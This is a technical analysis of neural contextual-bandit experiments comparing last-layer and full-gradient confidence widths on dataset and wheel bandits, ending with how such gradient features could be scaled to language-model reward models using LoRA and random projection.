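A greedy learner always takes the action with the highest estimate. In a classification bandit it partly corrects its own mistakes, because a wrong class gives a reward of 0, the network lowers its estimate for that class, and another class starts to look better. Riquelme and colleagues also begin every run by trying each action three times. They found that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent often provided enough exploration.

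Their linear models show this most clearly, because the features are the same with and without exploration. They ran a greedy version and a Thompson sampling version of ridge regression on the raw attributes, both with $\lambda = 0.25$. The greedy version had lower regret on four of the eight datasets. On two of these, Song and Census, it had the lowest regret of all 53 versions.

Mushroom is the main exception. The learner decides whether to eat each mushroom. Eating a safe one gives a reward of 5, while eating a poisonous one gives 5 or −35 with equal probability, an average of −15. Refusing always gives 0 and reveals nothing about the mushroom, so a learner that has had a few bad results can stop eating and never find out which kinds are safe. The regret of random play implies that about 52% of the mushrooms are safe, so a learner that refuses everything has about 53% of that regret. Three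 versions of black-box α-divergence had 54%, so they had apparently learned to eat almost nothing. Greedy ridge regression had 14%, compared with 2.4% for Thompson sampling.

Statlog, which contains sensor readings from space shuttle flights, is a milder case. One of its seven classes is correct about 80% of the time, and a learner can settle on it too early. Always choosing that class would give about 23% of the regret of random play.

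### NeuralLinear and the greedy network

Riquelme and colleagues used the same network architecture for every neural algorithm. The bandits lasted between 3,713 and 250,000 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 runs, reshuffling the examples each time. Most algorithms appear in three versions: one with settings guessed beforehand, one tuned on Mushroom and one tuned on Statlog. None uses a confidence ellipsoid built from gradients, so the study doesn't compare gradient features with final-layer features, but it does show how much a final-layer width adds to a network that doesn't explore.

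The table gives regret as a percentage of random play's regret. The linear model uses the raw attributes, with Thompson sampling from the exact posterior.

| Dataset | Greedy network | NeuralLinear | NeuralLinear tuned on Statlog | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 6.68 | 2.22 | 2.42 | 2.37 |
| Statlog | 2.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 7.34 |
| Covertype | 27.74 | 29.91 | 27.60 | 34.00 |
| Financial | 12.73 | 11.44 | 9.98 | 5.66 |
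| Jester | 69.93 | 75.43 | 71.11 | 61.87 |
| Adult | 83.09 | 87.31 | 85.00 | 76.80 |
| Song | 91.55 | 95.18 | 94.99 | 86.14 |
| Census | 38.58 | 55.34 | 37.25 | 32.56 |
| Published mean rank | 28.7 | 22 | 17.4 | 13.9 |
| Mean rank on these eight datasets | 24.9 | 26.1 | 19.3 | 14.6 |

NeuralLinear has a clearly better published mean rank than the greedy network (22 against 28.7, where lower is better), even though the greedy network had lower regret on five of the eight datasets. This seems to be because the published ranks average ten problems: the eight datasets and two settings of the wheel bandit, a synthetic problem that requires exploration. Ranking all 53 versions on those ten problems reproduces both published ranks exactly. On the datasets alone, the untuned NeuralLinear ranks slightly behind the greedy network.

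Small differences in mean rank are not very informative, because many of the 53 versions have nearly the same regret. One version of the greedy network takes a random action with a probability that starts at 1% and is multiplied by 0.999 each round, so it takes about ten random actions in a whole run. Its regret is within about two standard errors of the greedy network's on every dataset, but its mean rank across the eight datasets is 22.8, compared with 24.9 for the greedy network.

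The gap on Statlog is more informative. NeuralLinear made about 340 mistakes in 43,500 rounds and the greedy network about 1,060. The greedy network's standard error over 50 runs is 0.73, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs, while NeuralLinear's standard error is only 0.01. A few failed runs could produce this pattern. If about four of the 50 greedy runs had settled on the most common class, they would account for the whole difference in the averages. Exploration would then help little in a typical run and a lot in a few, which matters to someone who gets only one run.

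On Covertype, where the task is to predict the type of forest from maps and soil data, NeuralLinear made about 2,800 more mistakes than the greedy network in 150,000 rounds. Most of this gap probably comes from its prior. The version tuned on Statlog trains its network the same way as the untuned one and differs only in $\lambda$ and the noise prior, yet it does as well as the greedy network on Covertype. On Census, the same change cuts the regret from 55.34 to 37.25. Before seeing any data, the untuned version draws each last-layer weight with a standard deviation of roughly 2.4, compared with 0.13 for the tuned one. When rewards are 0 or 1, a standard deviation of 2.4 makes the first choices almost random.

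So on Census, the scale of the error bar mattered more than whether the learner had one. A comparison of two kinds of width therefore needs a separately tuned multiplier for each. Otherwise, the result may depend on which width better suits the shared multiplier.

Even the comparison with the greedy network doesn't isolate the effect of the width. The greedy network trained on 100 mini-batches every 20 rounds, while NeuralLinear's network trained on 20 mini-batches and used a different learning-rate schedule. NeuralLinear also solves for its output weights exactly after every round, whereas the greedy network's output weights change only during its training periods. Some of NeuralLinear's advantage on Statlog could come from these better output weights.

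The linear model's good rank also reflects the choice of datasets. In Financial, each action is a portfolio whose return is a linear combination of the stock price changes in the context, so the linear model is correct by construction. Financial is also the shortest problem, and Riquelme and colleagues remark that many algorithms explored too much at the start and had no time to benefit. The linear model falls behind on Statlog and Covertype, which need a non-linear representation.

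NeuralLinear took between 1.4 and 2.4 times as long as the greedy network, even though its network trained on a fifth as many mini-batches. NeuralLinear's matrix is about 100 by 100 per action, however many attributes there are. On Census, which has 389 attributes, NeuralLinear took 1.5 times as long as the greedy network, while the exact linear model took 4.5 times as long.

### Decoupling and gradient features

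Riquelme and colleagues suspect that NeuralLinear did well because it learns a representation with the network and then computes the uncertainty separately, with a formula. Methods that learn a distribution over all the weights by gradient descent did badly. Bayes by Backprop, which gives each weight its own mean and variance, had a published mean rank of 39.8. When Riquelme and colleagues applied it to a linear model, it chose actions using variances that had not finished training. Training it for longer between actions lowered its regret, but it never matched the exact solution of the same approximation.

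Xu and colleagues cite this result in support of exploring only in the last layer, but it is a reason to prefer both kinds of width to Bayes by Backprop, not one kind to the other. NeuralUCB, which uses the full-gradient width, also trains its network first and computes the uncertainty from a formula afterwards, so it has no half-trained variances either.

### NeuralUCB's own baselines

Zhou and colleagues tested NeuralUCB on Covertype, Statlog, MNIST and Magic, a two-class dataset, over 15,000 rounds and 10 runs each. They compared it with seven baselines:

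- LinUCB
- GLMUCB, which passes a linear prediction through a sigmoid function
- KernelUCB, with a fixed radial kernel on the raw inputs
- BootstrappedNN, which trains several networks on resampled data and follows a randomly chosen one
- Neural ε-Greedy, which trains the same network but explores at random
- NeuralUCB₀, with frozen gradients
- Neural ε-Greedy₀, which uses the frozen gradients with random exploration

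The experiments don't include NeuralLinear, although Zhou and colleagues discuss it. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether using the hidden-layer gradients improved on using the last layer alone.

Neural ε-Greedy is the most useful baseline because it differs from NeuralUCB only in how it explores. Zhou and colleagues report that its regret was between LinUCB's and NeuralUCB's. This suggests that using a gradient width is better than exploring at random, even with the diagonal approximation. Part of the gap may come from exploring at random at a constant rate. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and seven classes, this causes about 130 mistakes in 15,000 rounds, however well the network has learned. The smallest value in their search, 0.001, causes about 13.

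BootstrappedNN came close to NeuralUCB on some of the datasets. KernelUCB was at a disadvantage because it stopped adding observations after 1,000 rounds to save time. Zhou and colleagues tried several settings for each method and reported the best. This is fairer than using one setting for all methods, but it makes each method look better than it would for a user who could try only one setting.

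They also ran three synthetic problems, with rewards such as $10(x^\top a)^2$ and $\cos(3x^\top a)$ for a hidden vector $a$. The network had only 420 weights, and they mention the diagonal approximation only for the real datasets, so these runs apparently used the full $Z$. NeuralUCB again had lower regret than Neural ε-Greedy. This is the paper's best evidence for the exact full-gradient width, but these problems have no final-layer baseline either.

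Comparing NeuralUCB's result on Statlog with NeuralLinear's from the earlier study would not fill the gap, because the two studies differ in too many ways. Riquelme and colleagues ran Statlog for 43,500 rounds with two hidden layers, nine attributes and one network output per class. Zhou and colleagues ran it for 15,000 rounds with one hidden layer, eight attributes and a separate input block for each class.

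### The direct comparison

Xu and colleagues tested both kinds of confidence width in the same experiment, comparing Neural-LinUCB with NeuralUCB, NeuralLinear and LinUCB on Statlog, Magic and Covertype over 15,000 rounds and 10 repetitions. The networks had two hidden layers and were retrained every 100 rounds. All methods used $\lambda = 1$ and an exploration multiplier of 0.02, and NeuralUCB used only the diagonal of $Z$.

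Neural-LinUCB had the lowest regret on all three datasets, and LinUCB did worse than all the neural methods. Neural-LinUCB was also faster than NeuralUCB:

| Dataset | NeuralUCB (seconds) | Neural-LinUCB (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statlog | 19,028 | 783 | 24 |
| Magic | 18,579 | 7,263 | 2.6 |
| Covertype | 11,941 | 3,443 | 3.5 |

These times are weak evidence of how long a gradient width takes to compute. With the diagonal approximation, NeuralUCB needs one backward pass per action and one division per weight instead of a large matrix inversion, which should take far less than the 1.3 seconds that an average round took on Statlog. The Covertype network has about six times as many weights as the Statlog one, yet NeuralUCB finished sooner on Covertype. Neural-LinUCB took nine times as long on Magic as on Statlog, although Magic has only two actions. Retraining probably accounts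 for most of the time. It ran for up to 1,000 gradient steps but stopped early once the loss had almost stopped falling, which can happen at very different points on different datasets. Xu and colleagues also mention that Neural-LinUCB can retrain on only the latest 100 rounds. If they did this in the experiments, it would explain part of the difference.

Xu and colleagues give two possible reasons for the regret result. The diagonal approximation may have made NeuralUCB's exploration inaccurate, and exploring over all the weights may lead to "spurious local minima" that generalise poorly.

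The second reason is weak. NeuralUCB trains its network on past rewards and then explores by adding a bonus to each prediction, not by searching through the weights. The bonus isn't in the training loss, so it can affect training only through the data the learner collects. Neural-LinUCB also trains its hidden layers by gradient descent, so it could end up in a poor local minimum just as easily.

The diagonal is a more plausible cause, but the experiment contains at least two others. The first is the shared multiplier of 0.02, which doesn't give the two algorithms the same amount of exploration because they scale their widths differently. Zhou and colleagues had tuned NeuralUCB's multiplier separately for each problem.

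The two methods also predict rewards differently. Neural-LinUCB solves for its output weights after every round, so each reward affects the next prediction. NeuralUCB predicts with the network itself, which stays the same for 100 rounds at a time. Its network initially predicts 0 for every action, so with this schedule its first 100 choices, apart from three initial tries of each action, depend only on the widths. In the original experiments on real datasets, Zhou and colleagues switched to retraining every 100 rounds only after round 2,000.

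The results for NeuralLinear support this suspicion. Neural-LinUCB also had lower regret than NeuralLinear, although both compute widths from the last layer. So something other than the choice of features affected the ranking on these datasets, and it may also have contributed to NeuralUCB's higher regret.

A greedy network would have been a useful comparison here, but Xu and colleagues didn't include one. If the features of an untried input have length 1, a multiplier of 0.02 adds only 0.02 to its estimated reward, while the actual rewards are 0 or 1. So Neural-LinUCB may have been almost greedy, in which case the experiment mostly compared ways of predicting rewards.

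The last hidden layer in this experiment was also unusually small. The networks were 2,000 units wide, but that layer had only one output per dataset attribute: 9 for Statlog, 11 for Magic and 54 for Covertype. The matrix $A$ for Statlog therefore had 81 entries, and the learner could cover all nine directions within a few hundred rounds. A reward model with 4,096 last-layer features and limited comparisons is a much harder case for the final-layer confidence width.

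### The diagonal in linear models

Riquelme and colleagues tested diagonal approximations in linear models, where they could also compute the exact answer. There are two ways to make the matrix diagonal, and they are easy to confuse. One keeps the diagonal of the design matrix $M$ and then inverts it, as NeuralUCB does. The other inverts $M$ first and keeps the diagonal of the result. (Statisticians call $M$ the precision matrix and its inverse the covariance matrix, up to the noise variance.)

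For a single weight $i$, the first method gives a variance of $1/M_{ii}$ and the second gives $(M^{-1})_{ii}$, which is the exact value. The first variance is never larger than the second. In the earlier two-weight example, where all 100 gradients were $(1,1)$, the variance of each weight is 0.0099 by the first method and 0.50 by the second.

Keeping only the diagonal of $M$ treats both weights as well known, although the data determine only their sum, so a learner tends to explore too little. Keeping only the diagonal of the inverse gets each weight's variance right but ignores that their errors cancel. For another input with gradient $(1,1)$, this gives a width of 1.0 instead of 0.10, and the learner explores far too much.

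The results on the dataset bandits were lopsided. The table again gives regret as a percentage of random play's regret, for models with a fixed noise variance of 0.25.

| Dataset | Exact | Diagonal of $M$, then inverted | Inverted, then diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 6.12 | 9.48 | 17.67 |
| Statlog | 7.64 | 7.53 | 51.29 |
| Covertype | 34.40 | 34.40 | 95.48 |
| Financial | 7.26 | 4.58 | 9.59 |
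| Jester | 59.14 | 58.58 | 58.61 |
| Adult | 79.12 | 79.89 | 99.72 |
| Song | 87.17 | 87.03 | 94.14 |
| Census | 34.64 | 34.92 | 99.43 |
| Published mean rank | 16.4 | 15.8 | 30.6 |

Keeping only the diagonal of $M$ barely hurt performance on average, but keeping only the diagonal of the inverse left the learner close to random on Covertype, Adult and Census. The pattern was the same when the models also learned the noise variance, with published mean ranks of 13.9 for the exact posterior, 14.3 for the diagonal of $M$ and 33.1 for the diagonal of the inverse. On a simulated linear bandit with 20 actions, the diagonal of $M$ did better than the exact posterior. The diagonal of the inverse did worse with 30 features than with 15 because the learner explored too much in every direction.

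NeuralUCB uses the version that did well. At first sight this contradicts the explanation that Xu and colleagues give for its higher regret.

But the average combines two opposite effects. On Mushroom, where exploration matters most, regret rises from 6.12 with the exact posterior to 9.48 with the diagonal of $M$ and 14.28 with the greedy model. On Financial, where exploration is mostly wasted, regret falls from 7.26 to 4.58 to 2.18 in the same order. On both datasets, the diagonal of $M$ behaves like partial exploration. It looks harmless on average because exploring too little doesn't raise regret on most of these datasets. That would not protect a cautious learner that relies on the width to avoid unfamiliar responses.

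### Why gradients are a harder case

The linear models had between 9 and 389 attributes and thousands of rounds of data. With that much data, the exact widths soon become small for most inputs, so errors in approximating them have little effect on the choice of action. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the Statlog network had about 36,000 hidden-layer weights (if its input was just the nine attributes) and only 15,000 rounds. Most directions in the space of weights therefore never get any data, and the approximation's effect on them matters more.

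Gradients are also much more strongly correlated than typical attributes. The gradient for the first-layer weight from attribute $k$ to hidden unit $j$ is $x_k$ times a factor that depends on the unit. In a network with one hidden layer, this factor is the same for every input that activates the unit, so if two units are active on the same inputs, their gradients are exact multiples of each other. A wide network therefore contains many near-copies of each attribute, and the diagonal treats every copy as a separate feature.

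As an earlier example showed, the diagonal can greatly overstate the width of a familiar input when there are many weights. To see how this depends on the size of the network, take one feature and split it into $m$ identical copies, each scaled by $1/\sqrt m$ so that the total length stays 1. After $n$ observations, the exact squared width and its diagonal approximation are

$$\frac{1}{\lambda+n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\lambda+n/m}.$$

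If the learner keeps only the diagonal of $M$, it behaves as if it had $1/m$ as much data. For $m = 2{,}000$, $n = 15{,}000$ and $\lambda = 1$, the exact width is 0.008 and the approximate one is 0.34, about 42 times as large. So in a wide network, this approximation can cause the same excessive exploration of familiar inputs that ruined the other approximation in the linear tests.

Real hidden units switch on and off for different inputs, so they are not exact copies, and the true effect must be smaller. We can't estimate its size from the linear experiments, because they had no such copies. The explanation by Xu and colleagues is therefore plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it.

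Two more runs of the same experiment would come close to testing whether the diagonal approximation causes the gap in regret. The first is NeuralUCB with the exact width. For a network with 36,000 weights, $Z$ has about 1.3 billion entries and takes up 5 GB in 32-bit numbers, which fits on a single graphics card. The second is Neural-LinUCB with only the diagonal of $A$. If the first run eliminated the gap, the diagonal approximation would be the cause. If NeuralUCB still had higher regret with the exact width and a tuned multiplier, the next step would be to change how it makes predictions by solving for its output weights after every round, as Neural-LinUCB does.

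## Reading the comparisons where exploration is hard

Greedy learners do well on most dataset bandits, so those problems are poor tests of which width leads to better exploration. Riquelme and colleagues also designed an artificial problem, the wheel bandit, in which a single parameter $\delta$ controls how much exploration a learner needs.

### The wheel bandit

Each context is a random point in a disc of radius 1, and there are five actions. One is safe and has a mean reward of 1.2 wherever the point lies. The other four are risky and have a mean reward of 1.0 when the point is inside a circle of radius $\delta$. Outside that circle, the risky action that matches the point's quadrant has a mean reward of 50, while the other three stay at 1.0. The reward noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01.

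A point falls outside the circle with probability $1-\delta^2$, which is 75% at $\delta = 0.5$ and 2% at $\delta = 0.99$. At 0.99, each risky action gives a reward of 50 in only one context out of 201. A learner that keeps trying one loses 0.2 per failed attempt, which adds up to about 40 before the first success, and a single success more than makes up for that loss. But the learner doesn't have this information in advance. As in the dataset bandits, every run starts with three tries of each action. These tries yield at least one reward of 50 in 92% of runs at $\delta = 0.5$, but in only 6% at $\delta = 0.99$.

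The table gives regret as a percentage of random play's regret, averaged over 50 runs. The top two rows are calculated from the definition of the problem. The linear model has a fixed noise variance.

| Learner | $\delta=0.5$ | $0.7$ | $0.9$ | $0.95$ | $0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the safe action | 124 | 124 | 122 | 120 | 104 |
| Always the quadrant's risky action | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 21 |
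| Greedy network | 25.10 | 44.89 | 89.85 | 104.72 | 104.23 |
| BootstrappedNN | 5.87 | 28.47 | 90.62 | 102.59 | 101.76 |
| NeuralLinear | 1.10 | 1.77 | 4.32 | 11.42 | 52.64 |
| NeuralLinear tuned on Statlog | 1.36 | 8.70 | 21.93 | 35.97 | 76.23 |
| SGFS | 7.59 | 10.40 | 19.31 | 25.55 | 45.55 |
| Linear model | 1.10 | 1.73 | 4.95 | 10.31 | 42.59 |
| Linear model tuned on Statlog | 41.60 | 46.98 | 69.06 | 81.39 | 93.29 |

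At $\delta = 0.99$ the greedy network has the same regret as a learner that always takes the safe action. Bootstrapping barely helps, and Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the networks mostly agree with one another when rewards are this rare. The final-layer width makes a large difference here, unlike on most of the datasets. Up to $\delta = 0.95$, NeuralLinear has about a tenth of the greedy network's regret or less.

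On the wheel bandit at $\delta = 0.99$, the linear model and SGFS (stochastic gradient Fisher scoring) both had lower regret than NeuralLinear, by about three standard errors, although Riquelme and colleagues call NeuralLinear probably the best algorithm on that problem. SGFS adds noise to the training updates of every weight, so it explores through the hidden layers. But its two tuned versions had regrets of 77% and 87%, which makes it weak evidence for hidden-layer uncertainty. None of the algorithms in the study uses a full-gradient width.

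### What the wheel does not test

A linear model does well even though it can't represent a circle. It can learn to always take the risky action for the point's quadrant, ignoring the distance from the centre, because each risky action only has to get the highest prediction in its own quadrant. This rule loses only 0.2 on each point inside the circle.

NeuralLinear probably learned much the same rule. In the last 500 rounds its regret was 2.2% of random play's at $\delta = 0.9$ and 5.4% at 0.95, compared with 2.1% and 4.6% for the quadrant rule. The linear model had 2.9% and 5.5%. The original wheel therefore tests exploration but hardly tests representation. (On an adapted wheel in *Deep Neural Linear Bandits*, neural-linear learners did earn more than a linear one, so this depends on the details.)

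The wheel is also too easy a test of diagonal approximations. Keeping only the diagonal of the inverse matrix made the linear model perform very badly on several datasets, but on the wheel at $\delta = 0.99$ it gave a regret of 38%, compared with 43% for the exact posterior. The two coordinates of a random point in a disc are uncorrelated, unlike the entries of a network's gradient, so the wheel's design matrix starts out nearly diagonal.

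The scale of the error bar matters a great deal. Both linear rows in the table use the exact posterior and differ only in $\lambda$ and the assumed noise. The default version starts with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight, and the version tuned on Statlog starts with 0.03. At $\delta = 0.5$, the default version's regret is 1.1% and the tuned version's is 42%. NeuralLinear shows the same pattern. Its Statlog-tuned version had the best average rank on the datasets but is the worst of its three versions on the wheel for every $\delta$ from 0.7 upwards. Tuning the error bar's scale on a problem that needs little exploration may therefore produce a learner that can't explore.

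For the same reason, scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Deep Bandits Show-Off* (2021) reran the wheel with a linear baseline, whose regret was 61% at $\delta = 0.5$ and 94% at 0.99, much closer to that of the Statlog-tuned linear model than to that of the default one.

Knowledge of the problem can also reduce regret more than a better confidence width does. *Neural Processes* (2018) trained a model on many other wheels with random values of $\delta$ before testing it. At $\delta = 0.99$, its regret was only 22%, close to the quadrant rule's 21%. The model had already learned from this training that rewards of 50 exist, which it could not have learned from a confidence width.

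### Exact kernels on the dataset bandits

Most NeuralUCB experiments use a diagonal approximation, which is the other main obstacle to comparing the two confidence widths. Lisicki and colleagues avoided it by using the kernel form, with exact kernels for infinitely wide networks. They ran the kernel learners for 5,000 rounds on seven of the dataset bandits, with 10 runs each and no tuning.

The table gives total reward under Thompson sampling. It shows the better of two network depths for the kernel learner and the best of four versions for neural-linear, two of which use likelihood matching.

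| Dataset | Kernel learner | Best neural-linear version |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4,119 | 4,044 |
| Census | 3,186 | 2,726 |
| Covertype | 3,441 | 2,748 |
| Financial | 4,407 | 4,485 |
| Jester | 16,856 | 14,333 |
| Mushroom | 4,052 | 11,111 |
| Statlog | 4,820 | 4,872 |

The kernel learner was ahead on four datasets and within 2% on two. Its largest gain was on Covertype, where it chose the right class in 69% of rounds and the best neural-linear version in 55%. (Adult here means predicting a person's income bracket, an easier task than the occupation task in the earlier study.)

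The kernel changes the predicted rewards as well as the width, so the gain on Covertype can't be credited to the exact width alone. Lisicki and colleagues attribute the gain partly to more accurate predictions, and I think the predictions account for most of it. In the longer Covertype runs of Riquelme and colleagues, a greedy network did as well as NeuralLinear, so a better width could have helped little there. NeuralLinear was right in about 74% of those 150,000 rounds, which suggests that at 5,000 rounds the neural-linear learners were still short of data. Kernel methods tend to do well with little data. Running both learners greedily would separate the effect of the predictions from that of the width.

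The results also depend on whether the actions share a kernel matrix. Lisicki and colleagues gave each action its own. When they used one shared matrix instead, results improved considerably on Financial and Mushroom but got much worse on Covertype and Jester. NeuralUCB shares one network between all actions, so part of any difference from NeuralUCB could come from using separate matrices.

The kernel learner clearly failed only on Mushroom, where exploration matters most. Its rewards had a standard deviation of 4,974 across runs, larger than their mean. A learner that never eats a mushroom earns 0, so this spread could mean that about four runs in ten learned which mushrooms are safe and the rest stopped eating any.

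One likely cause is that the kernel learner assumes a fixed noise level. A poisonous mushroom can give a reward of −35, but the learner's random draws vary around the predicted reward with a standard deviation below 1, which is too small to make it try again after a few bad results. NeuralLinear can avoid this because it estimates the noise from the rewards.

### Three ways to compute the variance

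The kernel learner in that table doesn't use the full NTK variance. Lisicki and colleagues chose a distribution called the randomized prior, because it had done best on most of the datasets in preliminary tests. It describes an ensemble of infinitely wide networks, each of which starts from its own random function and trains with a ridge penalty $\gamma$. With $\Theta$ for the NTK, $K$ for the NNGP kernel and $a = (\Theta_{XX}+\gamma I)^{-1}\Theta_{Xx}$, the prediction and variance at a new input $x$ are

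$$\mu = a^\top y, \qquad \sigma^2 = K_{xx} - 2\,a^\top K_{Xx} + a^\top K_{XX}\,a .$$

The distribution with the full NTK variance, called NTKGP, makes the same prediction $\mu$. It differs only in its variance, which is the usual Gaussian process variance with the NTK as the kernel and $\gamma$ as the noise variance. Comparing these two distributions therefore varies the width while keeping the prediction formula fixed, unlike comparing NeuralUCB with neural-linear methods. The NNGP distribution uses the last-layer kernel $K$ in both the prediction and the variance.

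The randomized prior's variance has no term for noise in the rewards. The networks' predictions differ only because the networks started from different functions, and training soon removes that difference at inputs in the data. The table shows the standard deviation after repeated observations of one input, for networks with one hidden layer and $\gamma = 0.2$, the value Lisicki and colleagues used.

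| Observations | NNGP | Randomized prior | NTKGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.091 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.0099 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.0010 | 0.045 |

After ten observations, the randomized prior is almost greedy at that input, with a standard deviation 14 times smaller than those of the other two. This would explain why it suited datasets that need little exploration, and it may have contributed to the failure on Mushroom.

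### The noisy wheel

To test exploration and representation separately, Lisicki and colleagues added a second parameter, $\varepsilon$, to the wheel. They pass the original wheel's points through a five-layer ReLU network with random weights, and $\varepsilon$ sets the scale of the weights. A larger $\varepsilon$ warps the regions more and mixes some of their points together. When they checked this on three ordinary supervised learners, accuracy fell roughly linearly as $\varepsilon$ grew. They can therefore use $\varepsilon$ to vary how hard it is to learn where the high rewards are, without changing how rare those rewards are, which $\delta$ controls.

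They ran each distribution with both UCB and Thompson sampling on a grid of $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ values, with 10 runs of 5,000 rounds per cell. They scored each learner by its peripheral accuracy, the share of high-reward contexts in which it takes the right action.

NTKGP did best on average and was clearly ahead in the harder settings, especially with Thompson sampling. NNGP usually came second, ahead of the randomized prior. An ensemble without the ridge penalty did much worse than the rest and fell further behind as $\varepsilon$ grew. The choice of distribution made little difference when the problem needed little exploration, and all the methods failed at $\delta = 0.99$.

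NTKGP and the randomized prior use the same formula for predictions, so NTKGP's lead can't come from better predictions. Their data differ only because their confidence widths led them to different actions. This lead is better evidence for hidden-layer uncertainty than anything in the dataset bandits. It also fits the results of He and colleagues, who found that extra hidden-layer variance helped mainly on inputs unlike the training data. An exploring learner meets many such inputs early in a run, and once it has covered them the extra variance hardly matters.

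### More variance or better variance

NTKGP may have won simply because it explored more. Lisicki and colleagues used the same exploration setting, $\eta = 0.1$, for every distribution. Before any data is observed, NTKGP's variance is twice NNGP's with one hidden layer and three times NNGP's with two, so the same $\eta$ gives NTKGP larger exploration bonuses. On the original wheel, a change of scale alone had a large effect.

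The advantage of Thompson sampling has a similar problem. In the published algorithm, UCB adds $\eta/\sqrt\gamma$ standard deviations to each prediction, while Thompson sampling draws rewards with a spread of $\sqrt{\eta/\gamma}$ standard deviations. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, these multipliers are 0.22 and 0.71. The winning combination therefore had both the largest variance and the largest multiplier. Lisicki and colleagues tried to find values of $\eta$ at which UCB and Thompson sampling would perform similarly, but the results were inconclusive.

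Peripheral accuracy also favours exploration, because it excludes choices made inside the circle. A learner could take risky actions there in every round without lowering its score. The resulting regret is small at $\delta = 0.5$, but at 0.99 it is a fifth of random play's regret.

Still, scale alone can't explain the results. NNGP and the randomized prior start with the same variance, and NNGP usually did better on the noisy wheel even though its predictions come from a kernel that leaves out the hidden layers' contribution. The way the variance shrinks clearly matters. Tuning $\eta$ separately for NNGP and NTKGP would help show whether the hidden layers' contribution matters as well. If NNGP then matched NTKGP, a larger multiplier on a final-layer width might work as well in practice as including the hidden layers.

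The failure at $\delta = 0.99$ probably doesn't depend on the choice of layers, because the high-reward region is then a ring only 0.01 wide and every point in it lies next to points where the risky actions paid 1.0. Any confidence width that varies smoothly with the input will be small there. With NTKGP and Thompson sampling, 20 observations of a risky action at nearly the same point reduce the spread of its draws to about 0.07. The safe action's lead of 0.2 is then almost three times that spread, so the learner rarely tries the risky action again, even though finding a reward of 50 takes 201 tries on average. A cautious learner would likewise fail to anticipate a ring that paid −50, because both kinds of width would be small there.

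### Neural-linear on the noisy wheel

Lisicki and colleagues didn't run neural-linear on the noisy wheel, but they list doing so as future work. NNGP is a poor substitute because its features are untrained, and it is unclear how well neural-linear's training works when nearly all the rewards are the same.

Results on the original wheel suggest that neural-linear would be a serious competitor, at least for small $\varepsilon$. NeuralLinear's regret of 52.64% at $\delta = 0.99$ implies that it took the right action in between 49% and 70% of the high-reward contexts, depending on how much of the regret came from inside the circle. The kernel learners failed at that setting, although differences in run length and tuning could explain this.

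*Scalable Representation Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits with Constant Regret Guarantees* (Tirinzoni, Papini and colleagues, 2022), a later study, comes close to the missing test. Its baselines include both last-layer methods and NeuralUCB, and the original wheel is one of its problems. But that wheel doesn't vary the difficulty of the representation, so it can't replace the noisy wheel.

Tirinzoni and colleagues' method bears on when a final-layer width is enough. Suppose the rewards are exactly linear in the last-layer features. If the best actions' features are always $(1,0)$, a learner that takes only those actions never gets data along $(0,1)$ and has to explore to cover it. If the best actions have features $(1,0)$ in some contexts and $(0,1)$ in others, taking them shrinks the width in every direction. LinUCB's total regret then stays below a constant, however long it runs. The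 method trains the network towards such features by adding a loss term that encourages a larger smallest eigenvalue of $\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top$. The guarantee assumes that the last layer can express the true rewards, so it doesn't cover errors in the hidden layers.

A fair test on the noisy wheel would hold the network and its predictions fixed and vary only how much hidden-layer uncertainty enters the width. The method in *Martingale Posterior Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making* (2025) would suit this test because it keeps a full covariance matrix for the last layer and a low-rank one for the hidden layers. An experimenter could gradually raise the hidden-layer rank, tune the multiplier at each rank, and see at which values of $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ the regret falls.

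## Making gradient features fit a language-model reward model

The exact $Z$ would take up about 2.5 TB for the small MNIST network of Zhou and colleagues, and about 200 million TB for a reward model with 7 billion weights. A single gradient of that reward model takes up 28 GB at four bytes per weight, so storing the gradient differences for 100,000 comparisons would take 2,800 TB.

Most of the work on shrinking these objects comes from training data attribution, the study of which training examples affected a model's output. Its standard tool, the influence function, scores a training example by $g_{\text{test}}^\top M^{-1}g_{\text{train}}$, where $M$ is a design matrix of gradients. The squared width has the same form, with the new input's gradient on both sides, so the same approximations apply.

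### Gradients of LoRA weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, so that the layer uses $W + UV$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 128, $U$ and $V$ together have about 1 million weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. With $G$ for the gradient of the reward with respect to the full matrix, the LoRA gradients are

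$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial U} = GV^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial V} = U^\top G .$$

LoRA training normally starts with $U = 0$ and a random $V$. The gradient with respect to $V$ is then zero, and the gradient with respect to $U$ is $G$ with its 4,096 columns randomly mixed into 128. An untrained adapter therefore gives a random projection of the layer's full gradient. The adapter also leaves the network's output unchanged, so a developer can attach adapters to a finished reward model just to obtain gradients.

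The LoRA width leaves out weight changes that the adapters can't make, including every change in a layer without an adapter. If the penalty on each remaining change stays the same, leaving these out cannot increase the width, for the reason given earlier for the last layer. These omissions matter less if developers trained the reward model with LoRA, because the comparisons then affected only the adapters and the output layer. The output layer usually has no adapter, so $\phi(x)$ has to be appended to the LoRA gradient. Without it, the LoRA width can be smaller than the final-layer width.

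*ACTIVEDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the LoRA gradient is 1–2% of the size of the full gradient. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 70 to 140 million numbers, or 280 to 560 MB per response. The design matrix would still need at least 20,000 TB, so LoRA alone does not shrink the features enough.

LoRA also reduces computation. A forward pass takes roughly one multiplication per weight per token. A full backward pass takes about two, one to carry derivatives back through the layers and one to compute the weight gradients. LoRA avoids most of the multiplications for the weight gradients.

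### Random projection

A random projection multiplies the gradient by a matrix $P$ with $d$ rows, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. For Gaussian entries, the inner product of two projected gradients has the right mean, $g^\top g'$, and a standard deviation of

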